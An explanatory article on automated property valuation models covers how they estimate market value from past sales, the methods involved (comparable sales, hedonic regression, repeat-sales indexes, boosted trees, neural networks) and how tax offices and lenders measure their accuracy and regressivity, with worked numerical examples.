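# Automated property valuation: what decades of use show about specifying and overseeing algorithmic estimates

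## What is an automated valuation model, and what is it meant to estimate?

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer program that estimates the market value of a property from data on that property and on past sales. Local governments use AVMs to value property for taxation, and mortgage lenders use them to check that a house is worth enough to secure a loan. Websites such as Zillow and Redfin publish AVM estimates, and a few companies have bought homes largely on the basis of them. Some tax offices were already valuing homes by computer in the 1960s, so there is an unusually long record of what happens when people rely on these estimates. *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models* (Brown and Engler, 2023) ranks AVMs among the most established and complex algorithmic systems in the United States.

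The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) is the professional body for officials who value property for tax. Its advisory *Standard on Automated Valuation Models (AVMs)* (2018) defines an AVM more fully, as a mathematically based program that analysts use to estimate market value from data on location, market conditions and the property's features. The data is collected earlier, in a separate step. Nobody visits the house to run the program, so a new kitchen or a leaking roof affects the estimate only if it is already recorded in a database. US federal law has a much narrower definition, which six agencies explain in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). It covers only computerized models that mortgage lenders, and firms that package mortgages for investors, use to determine "the collateral worth" of a loan on someone's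 main home, so it excludes the same software when a tax office uses it.

An assessment is a value that a public office sets for property tax, and an appraisal is one that a professional valuer gives, usually for a mortgage. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) note in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, a study of 26 million US home sales, that both are estimates of market value and differ in how people use them.

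### Market value and sale price

Market value is the price a property would fetch in an open sale between unrelated, informed parties. US bank regulators define it as "the most probable price" the property should bring in a competitive market, given a reasonable time on sale, ordinary motives on both sides and no special financing or concessions. The IAAO standard that reprints this definition also defines fair market value as the amount a well-informed buyer "is justified in paying" and a well-informed seller in accepting. The two can differ in a housing bubble, when the most probable price may be well above what a careful buyer could justify. A model that works from sales records can estimate only the most probable price, because the records don't show whether the prices buyers paid were justified.

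Under either definition, market value is the price in a hypothetical sale on a particular date, and no one can observe it. Most homes do not sell in any given year. When a home does sell, one buyer and one seller negotiate the price, and a different pair might have agreed on a price several thousand dollars higher or lower.

Modelers therefore use the sale price, what a buyer paid, as a proxy. Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), who worked with the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois (Chicago and its suburbs), describe the sale price in *Fair Property Tax* as an observed proxy for an unobserved value. Smith and colleagues instead define market value as the price at which a property sells, and they discuss the limits of that choice. Their definition is convenient, but it treats every gap between estimate and price as an error in the estimate, even when the sale price was unusual.

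A sale price can differ from a property's market value for several well-known reasons. A bank that auctions a foreclosed house wants its money quickly and may take much less than a patient seller would. A father may sell to his daughter for half of what a stranger would pay. Concessions are harder to spot. If a house sells for $300,000 and the seller returns $12,000 toward the buyer's closing costs, the buyer has paid $288,000, but the public record may well show $300,000. In commercial sales, according to IAAO, the price often includes intangible items that are not part of the real estate.

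The usual remedy is to filter the sales. Smith and colleagues kept only arm's-length sales, those in which buyer and seller did not know each other. They also dropped distressed and foreclosed properties, on the assumption that a foreclosure auction price does not reflect the underlying value. Cook County's office also verifies sales before using them. Filtering catches the obvious cases but is probably less effective at catching a concession that nobody wrote down.

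Even after filtering the sales data, an assessor must value every home in the county from the prices of the few that sold, and those few may be unusual. Owners often repair and repaint before they sell, builders put whole streets of new houses on the market at once, and some kinds of home rarely come up for sale. IAAO advises checking that the sales resemble the wider stock of properties and giving no estimate where they do not. According to Brown and Engler, HouseCanary, a company that sells AVM estimates, has said that an AVM alone can appropriately value only 40 percent of homes. A lender can follow IAAO's advice and send an appraiser to the others, but a tax office must still give them a value.

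### Training data, held-out sales and the valuation ratio

A program derives its formula from a set of sales called its training data. How well the formula reproduces those sales is a poor guide to its quality, because a flexible enough model can fit the quirks of individual transactions and still value other houses poorly. Testers therefore keep some sales, called held-out sales, out of the training data and compare the model's estimates with their prices.

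The choice of which sales to hold out for testing matters because an assessor valuing homes this year has only earlier sales to go on. Smith and colleagues therefore trained their models on past years and tested them on the most recent one. Acevedo Villena and colleagues used 382,897 Cook County sales from 2016 to 2024, holding out some of them, and then ran a further test on 26,641 sales from 2025.

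The basic unit of comparison is the valuation ratio:

valuation ratio = estimated value ÷ sale price

A ratio of 1 means the estimate matched the sale price. If the model values a home at $300,000 and it sells for $250,000, the ratio is 1.2; if it sells for $375,000, the ratio is 0.8. Assessors collect many such ratios into a ratio study to see whether a set of valuations is too high, too low or uneven. The Federal Reserve (2018) compared one vendor's mid-2014 estimates with later or contemporary sale prices and found that only about half were within 10 percent of the price, roughly a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. Homeowners' own guesses were a little less accurate, with 40 percent in that range.

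The ratio divides the estimate by the sale price, so any gap between the sale price and market value distorts it. Suppose a home has a market value of $300,000 and its owner, in a hurry to move, accepts $270,000. A perfect estimate of market value then has a ratio of 1.11 and counts as an overvaluation.

### One estimate, four uses

A tax office, a lender, a visitor to a property website and a company that buys houses might all start from an AVM's $300,000 valuation of the same home, but they want to know different things.

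The tax office wants the home's fair share of the bill. Property tax is the largest discretionary source of revenue for US local governments, according to NBER's *Property Tax Assessments vs Market Values*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, and in many places the government first decides how much to raise and then divides it up:

tax on one home = total to be raised × (value of that home ÷ value of all homes)

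Say a town needs $10 million and its homes are worth $1 billion in all. The rate is 1 percent, and the owner of the $300,000 home owes $3,000. If the office overvalues every home in town by 10 percent, the rate that raises $10 million drops to about 0.91 percent and the owner still owes $3,000. If it overvalues this home alone by 10 percent, the owner owes close to $3,300, and everyone else pays very slightly less. So for this purpose, the consistency of the estimates matters far more than their general level, though the level matters too where the law fixes the rate. Errors can also last for years. Cook County, for example, revalues homes every three years. An owner whose assessment is too high has a reason to appeal, but hardly anyone has a reason to complain about an assessment that is too low, because the cost is spread thinly over all the other taxpayers.

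A lender wants to know how much it could recover if the borrower stopped paying. If a home is estimated at $300,000 and the lender lends 80 percent of that, the loan is $240,000. The borrower might then default while still owing most of it, forcing the lender to sell the home quickly. With a 15 percent discount for the forced sale and $20,000 in costs (both figures are illustrative), a home with a market value of $300,000 brings in $235,000, and the lender roughly breaks even. If the estimate was too high and the market value was only $270,000, the sale brings in $209,500. The lender is about $30,000 short, and the borrower has a debt that selling the home will not clear. An estimate that is too low protects the lender but hurts the borrower. If the $300,000 home is estimated at $270,000, an 80 percent loan is only $216,000, and the borrower must find another $24,000, pay a higher interest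 rate or give up the purchase.

Modelers remove forced sales from the training data, even though those sales contain the most information about what a lender would recover. Federal regulators do not ask for a separate estimate of that amount, and in their 2024 rule they use "worth" and "value" interchangeably when they discuss collateral. Lenders account for the gap between the estimated value and what they would recover outside the model, by lending less than the estimate. The effect of an error depends on whether anyone else checks the number. For a home equity line of credit, which lets an owner borrow against the part of the house already paid off, there is often no in-person appraisal, so the lender relies more on the AVM's estimate.

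Visitors to a property website mostly want to know a home's likely price today. Zillow reported an average of 198 million unique monthly visitors in 2022, and many people use such sites to decide what to ask or offer. For this purpose, an estimate that is too high is about as bad as one that is too low, though the errors affect different people. If the estimate is too high, a seller who trusts it may list at a price nobody will pay and wait months for a sale, while a buyer who trusts it may overpay. If it is too low, the seller may accept less than the home is worth. The company that publishes the estimate bears little of this harm directly.

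iBuyers are companies that make quick cash offers for homes, largely by algorithm, and then resell them. Opendoor and Offerpad are examples, as was Zillow until it closed that business. An iBuyer needs to estimate what a home will sell for some months from now, minus the cost of holding, repairing and selling it. If the home will resell for $310,000 and those costs come to $20,000, the company should pay no more than $290,000, even if $300,000 is a good estimate of today's price. Owners tend to turn down offers that are too low, which mostly just loses the company a deal, and to accept offers that are too high. A company whose errors average zero across all its offers can therefore still overpay for the homes it buys.

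Two people who want to know the same quantity may need different estimates if overestimating and underestimating cost them different amounts. If each dollar of overestimate costs *a* and each dollar of underestimate costs *b*, the estimate with the lowest expected cost is the one that the sale price has a probability of *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) of falling below. With equal costs, that is the median. For someone who loses three times as much per dollar from overestimating, it is the 25th percentile. If the $300,000 home has an even chance of selling below $300,000 and a one-in-four chance of selling below $280,000, the best estimate for that person is $280,000.

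In practice, nearly all AVMs predict a sale price, as Brown and Engler describe. Whoever uses that prediction makes the remaining adjustments, and may make them well or badly.

### From farm sales to machine learning

Before officials had sales data, they used cruder proxies for property value. In 17th-century England they taxed houses by counting hearths and stoves, and later windows, until people boarded up their windows or built houses with fewer of them (Jason, 2021, *How the Lincoln Institute Helped Bring Property Taxes into the Computer Age*). The statistical approach goes back at least to *A Statistical Analysis of Farm Sales in Blue Earth County, Minnesota* (Haas, 1922), a University of Minnesota dissertation that related the characteristics of farms to their market prices as a basis for appraising farmland. Economists came to use the term "hedonic" for studies of this kind, which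 treat the price of a property as the combined price of its features.

Tax offices began using computers in the 1960s, when many states began to require accurate disclosure of sale prices and a few large jurisdictions could afford the machines and the consultants to program them. The practice, which assessors called computer-assisted mass appraisal, spread slowly. Richard Almy, an appraisal expert quoted by Jason, estimated that probably no more than 400 of the roughly 13,500 assessing jurisdictions in the United States used it in 1975, and possibly fewer than 200. The methods were already fairly sophisticated. Ott (1976) worked out a way to correct computed values for location by giving more weight to recent sales close to the property. In the early 1980s the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, a research and teaching organization in Massachusetts, wrote software that a small-town assessor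 could run on a Radio Shack home computer, and gave it free to anyone who took a week-long course.

Brown and Engler date the wider commercial sale of AVMs to the late 1980s, when computing became cheaper and data easier to get. AVMs are usually said to have become important in mortgage lending in the 1990s, though there is little good documentation of this. *Automated Valuation Models* (Siddiqi, 2016), a trade-press article, also places their rise in that decade. IAAO adopted its first AVM standard in 2003 (Ripperger and Dettbarn, 2017, *New developments with IAAO standards*). Zillow launched its website in 2006 and published estimates, called Zestimates, for millions of homes without their owners requesting them.

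Assessors' offices adopted machine learning later. Cook County had valued homes with a separate linear regression for each township. It tested alternatives in 2019 and 2020, and in 2021 moved to a single county-wide model of gradient-boosted trees. This method adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. *A comparative study on artificial intelligence based automated valuation models* (IAAO Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, 2026) tested a range of methods on data from Belfast, Eindhoven and Adams County in the United States, and found that models combining many trees beat traditional regression in all three places.

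Most assessors may still use neither. Smith and colleagues cite a 2019 survey as finding that just 16 percent of assessors' offices use AVMs. *2019 Survey on the Use of Automated Valuation Models* (Bidanset and Rakow, 2022), which analyzes that survey, reports that it covered 819 people in at least 400 offices. The 16 percent is the share of those people who reported a regression-based AVM, so it is only a rough guide to the share of offices. Smith and colleagues also warn that surveys of this kind are not representative. Larger jurisdictions were much more likely to have adopted the models, so the share of homes valued this way was probably well above 16 percent. The most common reason for not using them was a belief that the existing method worked just as well.

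That figure is seven years old, and adoption has clearly grown since then, though it is hard to say by how much. Schaefer (2026), a member of California's property tax oversight board, wrote in August that multiple county assessors in the state had already adopted AI and that many were trying to, "with mixed results." He gave no count and proposed that the board hold a hearing to find out.

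## How does a model turn past sales into a value?

Every AVM starts from the idea that a home should sell for about what similar homes have sold for, after adjustments for the differences. The methods differ mainly in where the adjustments come from. We can compare them by valuing one invented home as of January 1, 2026. The home has 1,500 square feet, two bathrooms and no garage. It is 50 years old and last sold in 2019 for $220,000.

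### Comparable sales

An appraiser picks a few recent sales of similar homes nearby, adjusts each price for differences from the home being valued, and averages the results. A program can do the same, using a formula instead of the appraiser's judgment to measure similarity.

Suppose the program picks three sales. The first home sold last month for $312,000 and is 100 square feet larger than the home being valued. At $120 per square foot, the program subtracts $12,000 and gets $300,000. The second sold a year ago for $290,000, and local prices have risen 4 percent since, so its adjusted price is $301,600. The third sold for $325,000 but has a garage worth about $15,000, so its adjusted price is $310,000. The plain average is about $303,900. If the program gives half the weight to the $300,000 figure, as the closest match, and a quarter to each of the others, the estimate is $302,900.

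The choice of sales affects the estimate. Without the home that has a garage, the plain average would be $300,800. The Appraisal Foundation's *Valuation Advisory #5* gives official guidance on how AVMs should choose sales. The adjustments, such as the $120 per square foot, also affect the estimate. An appraiser may base these figures on experience, but many take them from a statistical model, which IAAO lists as a common use of AVMs.

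### Hedonic regression

A hedonic regression estimates all the adjustments at once from a large set of sales. With invented coefficients, the equation might be:

ln(price) = 8.10 + 0.60 × ln(square feet) + 0.08 × bathrooms − 0.003 × age + 0.05 × garage + 0.12

Here ln is the natural logarithm, "garage" is 1 for a home that has one and 0 otherwise, and 0.12 is the premium for this home's neighborhood. For the invented home:

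ln(price) = 8.10 + 4.388 + 0.16 − 0.15 + 0 + 0.12 = 12.618

Undoing the logarithm gives a price of about $302,000.

Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the price, each feature changes the value by a percentage. A third bathroom adds 8.3 percent, which is about $25,000 for this home and $83,000 for a million-dollar one. A simpler equation adds the same dollar amount for a given feature in every home. The Cook County Assessor's Office gives a hypothetical example in *How Residential Property Is Valued*, in which each square foot adds $50, each year of age subtracts $500 and a porch adds $5,000.

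IAAO divides model building into specification, in which an analyst chooses the variables and the form of the equation, and calibration, which finds the coefficients. Calibration usually uses least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual log prices. IAAO recommends at least five sales for every variable, and preferably fifteen. It also tells analysts to check that the coefficients make sense. If extra floor area appears to lower the price, for example, the analyst should change the specification.

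Anyone can inspect the coefficients, which makes a regression fairly easy to explain to a taxpayer. But the analyst has to anticipate every complication. In the equation above, a bathroom adds 8.3 percent regardless of the home's neighborhood or size, because the analyst included no term that lets the figure vary.

### Repeat-sales indexing

It's also possible to ignore the features and update the home's own last price. Suppose an index of local home prices stood at 160 when the home sold in 2019 and stands at 220 now:

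$220,000 × (220 ÷ 160) = $302,500

The index comes from homes that have sold at least twice. If a home is unchanged between two sales, the change in its price mostly reflects the market. For a home that sold in year *s* and again in year *t*, the model is:

ln(later price ÷ earlier price) = *I*(*t*) − *I*(*s*) + error

A regression then finds the yearly values of *I* that best fit all the pairs, and the exponentials of those values form the index. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines*, which tell banks how to value collateral, call AVMs of this type index models and also describe blended models, which combine elements of the index and hedonic methods.

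The 2019 buyer walked through the house, so the old price reflects the layout, the light and other things that no database records. But anything unusual about that sale also carries over into the estimate. If the seller was in a hurry and took $20,000 less than the home was worth, today's estimate is $27,500 too low. The method also misses any changes the owner has made since, and it can't value a home with no earlier sale on record.

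### Gradient-boosted trees

Boosted trees find the complications that a regression analyst would have to add to the model by hand. They start with a crude estimate and correct it repeatedly. The table shows two rounds of correction on four invented sales, with prices in thousands of dollars.

| Home | Square feet | Near a station | Sale price | Starting estimate | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
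| A | 1,000 | No | 200 | 305 | 225 | 195 |
| B | 1,100 | Yes | 250 | 305 | 225 | 255 |
| C | 1,900 | No | 350 | 305 | 385 | 355 |
| D | 2,000 | Yes | 420 | 305 | 385 | 415 |

The model starts by estimating every home at the average price, $305,000. Subtracting that from the sale prices leaves errors of −$105,000, −$55,000, +$45,000 and +$115,000. The training program then tries every yes-or-no split of the homes and keeps the one that reduces the squared errors most, which here is a split by size. The errors average −$80,000 for the two small homes and +$80,000 for the two large ones, so the first tree lowers the estimates for the small homes by $80,000 and raises those for the large ones by the same amount.

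The errors are now −25, +25, −35 and +35. The best split is now between homes far from the station, with an average error of −30, and homes near it, with an average error of +30. The second tree applies those corrections, after which no estimate is more than $5,000 off. To value an unsold home of 1,050 square feet near the station, the model applies the same corrections: 305 − 80 + 30 = 255, or $255,000.

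With enough trees, the model could reproduce every training price exactly, including the quirks of individual sales. Modelers guard against this by applying only a fraction of each tree's correction and stopping when more trees no longer reduce the error on sales outside the training data. Each tree in a real model also makes many splits. Acevedo Villena and colleagues used 994 trees in their reconstruction of Cook County's model.

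In the table, being near a station adds the same $60,000 to every home because each tree makes only one split. A tree that splits on location and then on the number of bedrooms can give a bedroom different values in different places. According to *model-res-avm* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2023), the public code and documentation for the county's model, an extra bedroom adds $50,000 to some homes and almost nothing to others. Because the effect varies, the office has no single coefficient to show an owner. The office says it put performance ahead of easy interpretation.

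### Neural networks

A neural network passes the data through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the weights in all the layers together. It is attractive for valuation mainly because one network can do several jobs that used to need separate models.

Zillow used to value homes in four steps, usually county by county, as it explains in *Building the Neural Zestimate*. It calculated how prices in the region had moved, adjusted old sale prices for those movements, trained several models on the adjusted prices, and combined their estimates. It trained the price-adjustment model separately from the valuation models, so it could not tune the whole sequence for accuracy. In June 2021 it replaced thousands of regional models with one national network that does all of this together, and it has since used that network for the values on its pages for individual homes.

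A national model still needs very local information. Zillow divides the map into grids of small, medium and large tiles, and the network's inputs include the tile of each size that a home falls in. During training, the network assigns each tile a list of numbers, called an embedding, that captures how location affects price there. It is hard to handle so many separate places with tree methods. The large tiles presumably help most where few homes have sold in the small tile.

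The network receives the date as a long-run trend plus a repeating seasonal cycle. If it treated each year as a separate category, a home's value could jump between December 31 and January 1 for no reason.

### Cook County's workflow

Choosing a method is only one part of valuing a home. Cook County's assessor values about 1.1 million homes and publishes the code for the whole process, so anyone can follow it from the sales records to the mailed notice. The assessor uses a separate model for condominiums.

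The Cook County Assessor's Office begins with about nine years of sales and tries to remove those that don't reflect the market. Its code for this step, *model-sales-val*, checks for signs such as a buyer and seller with the same last name, a company as a party, or a seller who owned the home for less than a year. To be flagged, a sale with one of these signs must also have an unusual price, typically two standard deviations from the average for similar properties over the past year. A sufficiently extreme price can be enough on its own. In March 2024 the code was flagging about 6.9 percent of sales. If a father sells to his daughter at half price, the sale will probably be flagged, but a sale with a 10 percent family discount will usually stay in the data. For the 2026 model, the office greatly expanded its hand review of sales, and an analyst's decision now overrides the code's.

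Next come the features. Acevedo Villena and colleagues used 95 of them from the county's system:

- 30 describe the property, such as its floor area, age and number of rooms.
- 26 measure distances to things like transit, parks and main roads.
- 16 are Census figures for the area, including income and education.
- The remaining 23 cover location, the date of sale and the shape of the lot.

The office tested crime rates as well, but they added little to what income and neighborhood already predicted.

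The office trains boosted trees on the logarithm of the sale price. Acevedo Villena and colleagues write the quantity that training minimizes, known as the loss, as:

loss = average of (ln(estimate) − ln(sale price))²

This makes errors count by percentage. Valuing a $200,000 home at $220,000 counts as much as valuing a $1 million home at $1.1 million. If the loss used dollars, the error on the more expensive home would count 25 times as much, and training would focus on expensive homes.

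Logarithms also change what the model estimates. Suppose a home is equally likely to sell for $250,000 or $360,000. The average price is $305,000, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives $300,000. The difference grows as prices become harder to predict.

The office holds out the newest 10 percent of sales to test a model. To choose settings, such as the number of trees, it tests candidate models on some of the older 90 percent. The documentation is inconsistent about how it does this second kind of test. The main text describes testing on sales that come after the training sales, but the list of changes records a switch in 2024 to a method that ignores dates. Acevedo Villena and colleagues kept the sales in chronological order. They used seven periods, each starting in 2016 and ending later than the one before, and tested on the newest tenth of each.

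Once satisfied, the office retrains the model on all the sales, including the held-out ones, so that the final version uses the latest prices. It then enters January 1 of the assessment year as the sale date for every home and runs the model.

People adjust the results before anyone receives a bill. The office gives nearly identical townhouses in a complex their average value, and it rounds most values to the nearest $1,000 to show that they are estimates. Analysts then review the values by neighborhood and correct those of individual homes. Owners get a notice by mail and can appeal. Since September 2025, they have also been able to look up the five sales that mattered most to the model's value for their home (Cook County Assessor's Office, *Does Location Really Matter*, 2025). These sales resemble a list of comparables, though the model never explicitly selects any.

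### Confidence ranges and cascades

A lender who receives an estimate of $300,000 also wants to know how far off it might be. The usual measure is the forecast standard deviation (FSD), the expected spread of sale prices around the estimate, as a percentage. It can be estimated by measuring how the spread of the model's errors on held-out sales varies with factors such as the number of similar homes that sold nearby. If errors for homes like this one have a standard deviation of 10 percent, the FSD is 10 percent.

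Zillow trains its network to produce a range directly, by a method called quantile regression. For example, to get a low figure that the sale price has a one-in-ten chance of falling below, Zillow penalizes each dollar of overestimate nine times as heavily as each dollar of underestimate during training. Reversing the penalties gives a high figure. If the range is too wide, Zillow publishes no estimate.

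An FSD of 10 percent means that about 68 percent of sale prices should fall within 10 percent of the estimate, and about 95 percent within 20 percent. These percentages describe a large group of homes and don't guarantee the accuracy of any one estimate. Gordon ran collateral modeling at the mortgage company Freddie Mac when he wrote *Metrics Matter* in 2005. In that article, he advises lenders to check the FSDs by gathering sales too recent to appear in public records and counting how many prices fall inside the ranges. If far fewer than 68 percent fall within one FSD of the estimate, the FSDs are too small. The test can mislead if buyers and sellers have seen the estimates and moved their prices toward them.

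Many vendors turn the FSD into a confidence score. The vendor Clear Capital explains in *When to use AVMs and appraisals in property valuation* that its score is 1 minus the FSD, so an FSD of 10 percent becomes 90 percent confidence. That score corresponds to a 68 percent chance that the estimate is within 10 percent of the sale price, but it is easy to misread as a 90 percent chance of being right. The table compares the two for an estimate of $300,000, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution.

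| FSD | Range that should contain 68% of prices | Score of 1 minus FSD | Chance of being within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $285,000–$315,000 | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | $270,000–$330,000 | 90% | 68% |
| 20% | $240,000–$360,000 | 80% | 38% |

Other vendors use letters or words. According to *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs* (Dohnert, 2025), three vendors might rate the same property "92," "B" and "High." MISMO, a standards body for the mortgage industry, responded with a common score from 0 to 100 percent, based on whether the estimate is within 10 percent of market value. This score is close to the last column of the table and much easier to interpret. Adoption may take a while, since the Appraisal Institute's newsletter, *MISMO’s AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar*, still called it a proposed standard in April 2026.

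A lender can use the FSD to work out the chance that a home would sell for less than the loan. For a $270,000 loan on the $300,000 home, that chance is about 16 percent if the FSD is 10 percent and about 31 percent if it is 20 percent.

Most lenders set a minimum level of confidence and seek another valuation when an estimate falls below it. They often arrange several AVMs in a cascade, ranked by how well each has performed in tests, as National Mortgage Professional's *Understanding AVM Cascades for Compliance and Efficiency* (2012) describes. Suppose a lender accepts an FSD of up to 13 percent, which was Freddie Mac's limit for "high" confidence in 2005. The top-ranked model returns $310,000 with an FSD of 18 percent, so the lender discards that estimate and runs the next model. That model returns $296,000 with an FSD of 9 percent, and the lender uses this value. If no model meets the limit,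 the lender orders an appraisal or some other valuation involving a person.

A cascade works only if the lender sets the order and the limits in advance. Otherwise a loan officer could run every model and keep the highest figure. The federal guidelines call this "value shopping" and tell banks to prevent it. IAAO considers such manipulation the main weakness of cascades. The guidelines also tell banks to identify when they should not use an AVM at all, such as after a natural disaster.

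### The condition of the home

A hedonic regression, a boosted-tree model and a neural network will each give nearly the same value to two houses with identical records, even if one has a new kitchen and the other has rotten floors. A confidence range can be wide enough to allow for the usual variation in condition, but it can't show which house has the rotten floors.

Buyers can learn a home's condition by touring it and hiring an inspector, as Smith and colleagues point out, but assessors generally can't. Cook County's staff have access only to the outside of buildings and learn about interior work mostly from permits. The county does record each home's condition, but more than 98 percent of homes have the same entry, so the office leaves it out of the model. The office acknowledges that a run-down mansion in a good location may be significantly overvalued as a result.

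Owners could supply the missing details, but someone with a new kitchen has good reason to tell a listing website and little reason to tell the tax office. Under the federal guidelines, a lender's valuation must address the property's actual condition and cannot just assume that it is "average." A bank that relies on an AVM may therefore also need an inspection or other evidence of condition.

Photographs can supply some of the missing information. *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm* describes how Zillow trained neural networks for an earlier version of the Zestimate on millions of home photos to recognize signs of quality, such as granite countertops. Listing descriptions also help, but they can be ambiguous. Zillow notes that "pool" may refer to a swimming pool or a pool table.

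Image models have improved a great deal since then, and those of 2025 and 2026 can describe a room's condition in plain language. It is less clear how much they have improved valuations. They still need photographs, which are easiest to get for homes that were recently on the market. Sellers also choose flattering pictures, and a photo from a 2019 listing can't show a leak that began in 2024. Cook County still leaves photographs out of its model because it has no reliable way to use them.

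## How is accuracy measured, and how can the measurement mislead?

Companies that sell or publish AVM estimates usually describe their accuracy with an error rate. Each estimate's error is the gap between it and the sale price, as a percentage of the price, whether the estimate is too high or too low. The median absolute error is the middle gap, so half of the estimates are closer to the price than that. Another common figure is the share of estimates within 10 percent of the price.

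Both figures mean little without the model's coverage, which is the share of homes it gives an estimate for. Zillow has data on more than 124 million US homes and publishes values for 116 million, or about 94 percent. A company can improve its error rate by reducing its coverage. Suppose a model values 1,000 homes and 700 of the estimates are within 10 percent of the price. If the company withholds the 300 least certain estimates, of which 120 were within 10 percent, the share rises from 70 to 83 percent (580 of 700), though no estimate has changed. Withholding them may be sensible, but the two percentages aren't comparable.

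The table shows five invented homes that a model has valued and that have since sold.

| Home | Estimate | Sale price | Valuation ratio | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120,000 | $100,000 | 1.20 | 20% |
| B | $216,000 | $200,000 | 1.08 | 8% |
| C | $300,000 | $300,000 | 1.00 | 0% |
| D | $380,000 | $400,000 | 0.95 | 5% |
| E | $460,000 | $500,000 | 0.92 | 8% |

The median absolute error is 8 percent, and four of the five estimates are within 10 percent of the price. Those are respectable figures, but the two cheapest homes are overvalued and the two most expensive are undervalued. This pattern, in which cheaper homes have higher valuation ratios than expensive ones, is called regressivity. An error rate can't show regressivity because it doesn't account for the direction of each error or the price of the home.

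Research on machine learning often reports root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. For these homes, it is about $23,000. Home E's estimate is only 8 percent off but accounts for 60 percent of the squared error, while Home A's is 20 percent off and accounts for 15 percent. So a model can have a low RMSE in dollars while valuing cheap homes badly. Acevedo Villena and colleagues cite a review by Zilli, Bastos and Silva of 22 machine-learning studies of mass appraisal, in which 82 percent of the studies reported RMSE and only 14 percent reported the price-related differential, a basic check for regressivity.

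### The ratio-study statistics

Tax offices use their own statistics to measure accuracy. The current guidance is IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2013). A proposed replacement, IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026), is an exposure draft, published for comment.

The coefficient of dispersion (COD) measures how widely the valuation ratios scatter:

COD = 100 × (average distance of the ratios from the median ratio) ÷ median ratio

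The median ratio for the five homes is 1.00. The individual ratios differ from it by 0.20, 0.08, 0, 0.05 and 0.08, an average of 0.082, so the COD is 8.2. IAAO's range for a mixed stock of houses is 5 to 15.

The COD depends only on how consistent the values are with each other. If the office raised all five by 20 percent, the median absolute error would go from 8 to 20 percent and no estimate would be within 10 percent of the price, but the COD would still be 8.2. This suits a tax office that divides a fixed bill among owners, but a lender would also need the error rate.

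The price-related differential (PRD) compares two averages:

PRD = average ratio ÷ (sum of estimates ÷ sum of sale prices)

The price-related differential (PRD) is the average ratio of estimate to price divided by the ratio of total estimates to total prices. The average weights every home equally, while expensive homes have more influence on the ratio of totals. If expensive homes have lower ratios, the ratio of totals is smaller than the average and the PRD is above 1. Here the average ratio is 1.03, and the estimates add up to $1,476,000 against prices of $1,500,000, a ratio of 0.984. The PRD is 1.03 ÷ 0.984 = 1.047. This is above IAAO's range of 0.98 to 1.03, so the estimates fail on regressivity, although they pass on scatter.

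People have long doubted the price-related differential (PRD). According to the Nebraska Tax Equalization and Review Commission, the US Census Bureau developed it in 1957, and the first IAAO standard in 1980 warned that it contained a bias of its own. That standard treated any PRD from 0.90 to 1.10 as inconclusive. A few very expensive homes can also have a large effect on the result.

Price-related bias (PRB) is the slope of a line through all the ratios. The analyst needs some measure of each home's value to put on the horizontal axis, and uses the average of its price and its estimate:

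value proxy = ½ × (sale price + estimate ÷ median ratio)

The PRB is then the slope in this regression:

(ratio − median ratio) ÷ median ratio = constant + PRB × log₂(value proxy ÷ median value proxy) + error

Because the logarithm is to base 2, the PRB is the proportional change in the ratio each time a home's value doubles. It is −0.134 for the five homes, so the ratio falls by about 13 percent with each doubling. IAAO prefers a figure between −0.05 and 0.05.

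The vertical equity indicator (VEI) is the main addition in the 2026 draft. An analyst sorts the sales by the same value proxy and splits them into equal groups: halves for 20 to 50 sales, quarters for 51 to 500, and tenths for more than 500. Then:

VEI = 100 × (median ratio of the top group − median ratio of the bottom group) ÷ overall median ratio

A negative VEI indicates regressivity, and the proposed acceptable range is −10 to 10 percent. A result outside that range counts as a failure only if it is too large to attribute to sampling error. To test this, the analyst calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for each group's median and measures the gap between the nearest ends of the two intervals. The result fails only if that gap also exceeds 10 percent of the overall median.

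These statistics can contradict each other. In the worked example in IAAO's draft, with 54 sales, the median ratio is 0.728 in the cheapest quarter and 1.149 in the most expensive. The VEI of 48.5 percent and the PRB of 0.187 both indicate that the office has strongly overvalued expensive homes relative to cheap ones. But the PRD is 0.993, well inside its acceptable range. Smith and colleagues used three measures of regressivity in their national study because each measure has shortcomings and the three do not always agree.

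### Why fair values can look regressive

Much of the disagreement comes from the sale price, which is the denominator of every ratio. A home that sells for less than it is worth has both a low price and a high ratio, so low prices tend to accompany high ratios even when the estimated values are right.

Suppose an office values four homes at exactly their market value, two at $200,000 and two at $400,000. In each pair, one sells for 10 percent less than that and the other for 10 percent more. The prices are $180,000, $220,000, $360,000 and $440,000, and the ratios of valuation to price are 1.11, 0.91, 1.11 and 0.91. The table shows the slope of the ratios against three different measures of value, calculated as for the PRB.

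| Measure of value | Slope |
|---|---|
| Sale price alone | −0.053 |
| Average of price and estimate (as in the PRB) | −0.028 |
| Estimate alone | 0 |

With the sale price alone as the proxy, the slope for a perfect set of values would fall just outside the range of −0.05 to 0.05. The averaged proxy halves the slope and brings it inside the range, but doesn't remove the bias.

Using the estimate alone gives the right answer here only because the estimates have no errors. When estimates do have errors, a home that the model overvalues has both a high estimate and a high ratio, so expensive homes appear overvalued. IAAO therefore recommends using the average to reduce both biases. Suppose the chance errors in log prices and log estimates have variances *p* and *e*, and are unrelated to each other or to market value. The false covariance between ratio and value is then −*p* with the sale price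 alone, +*e* with the estimate alone and roughly (*e* − *p*) ÷ 2 with the average. The biases cancel only if *e* and *p* are equal. If a model's estimates are much noisier than prices, the average can hide some real regressivity.

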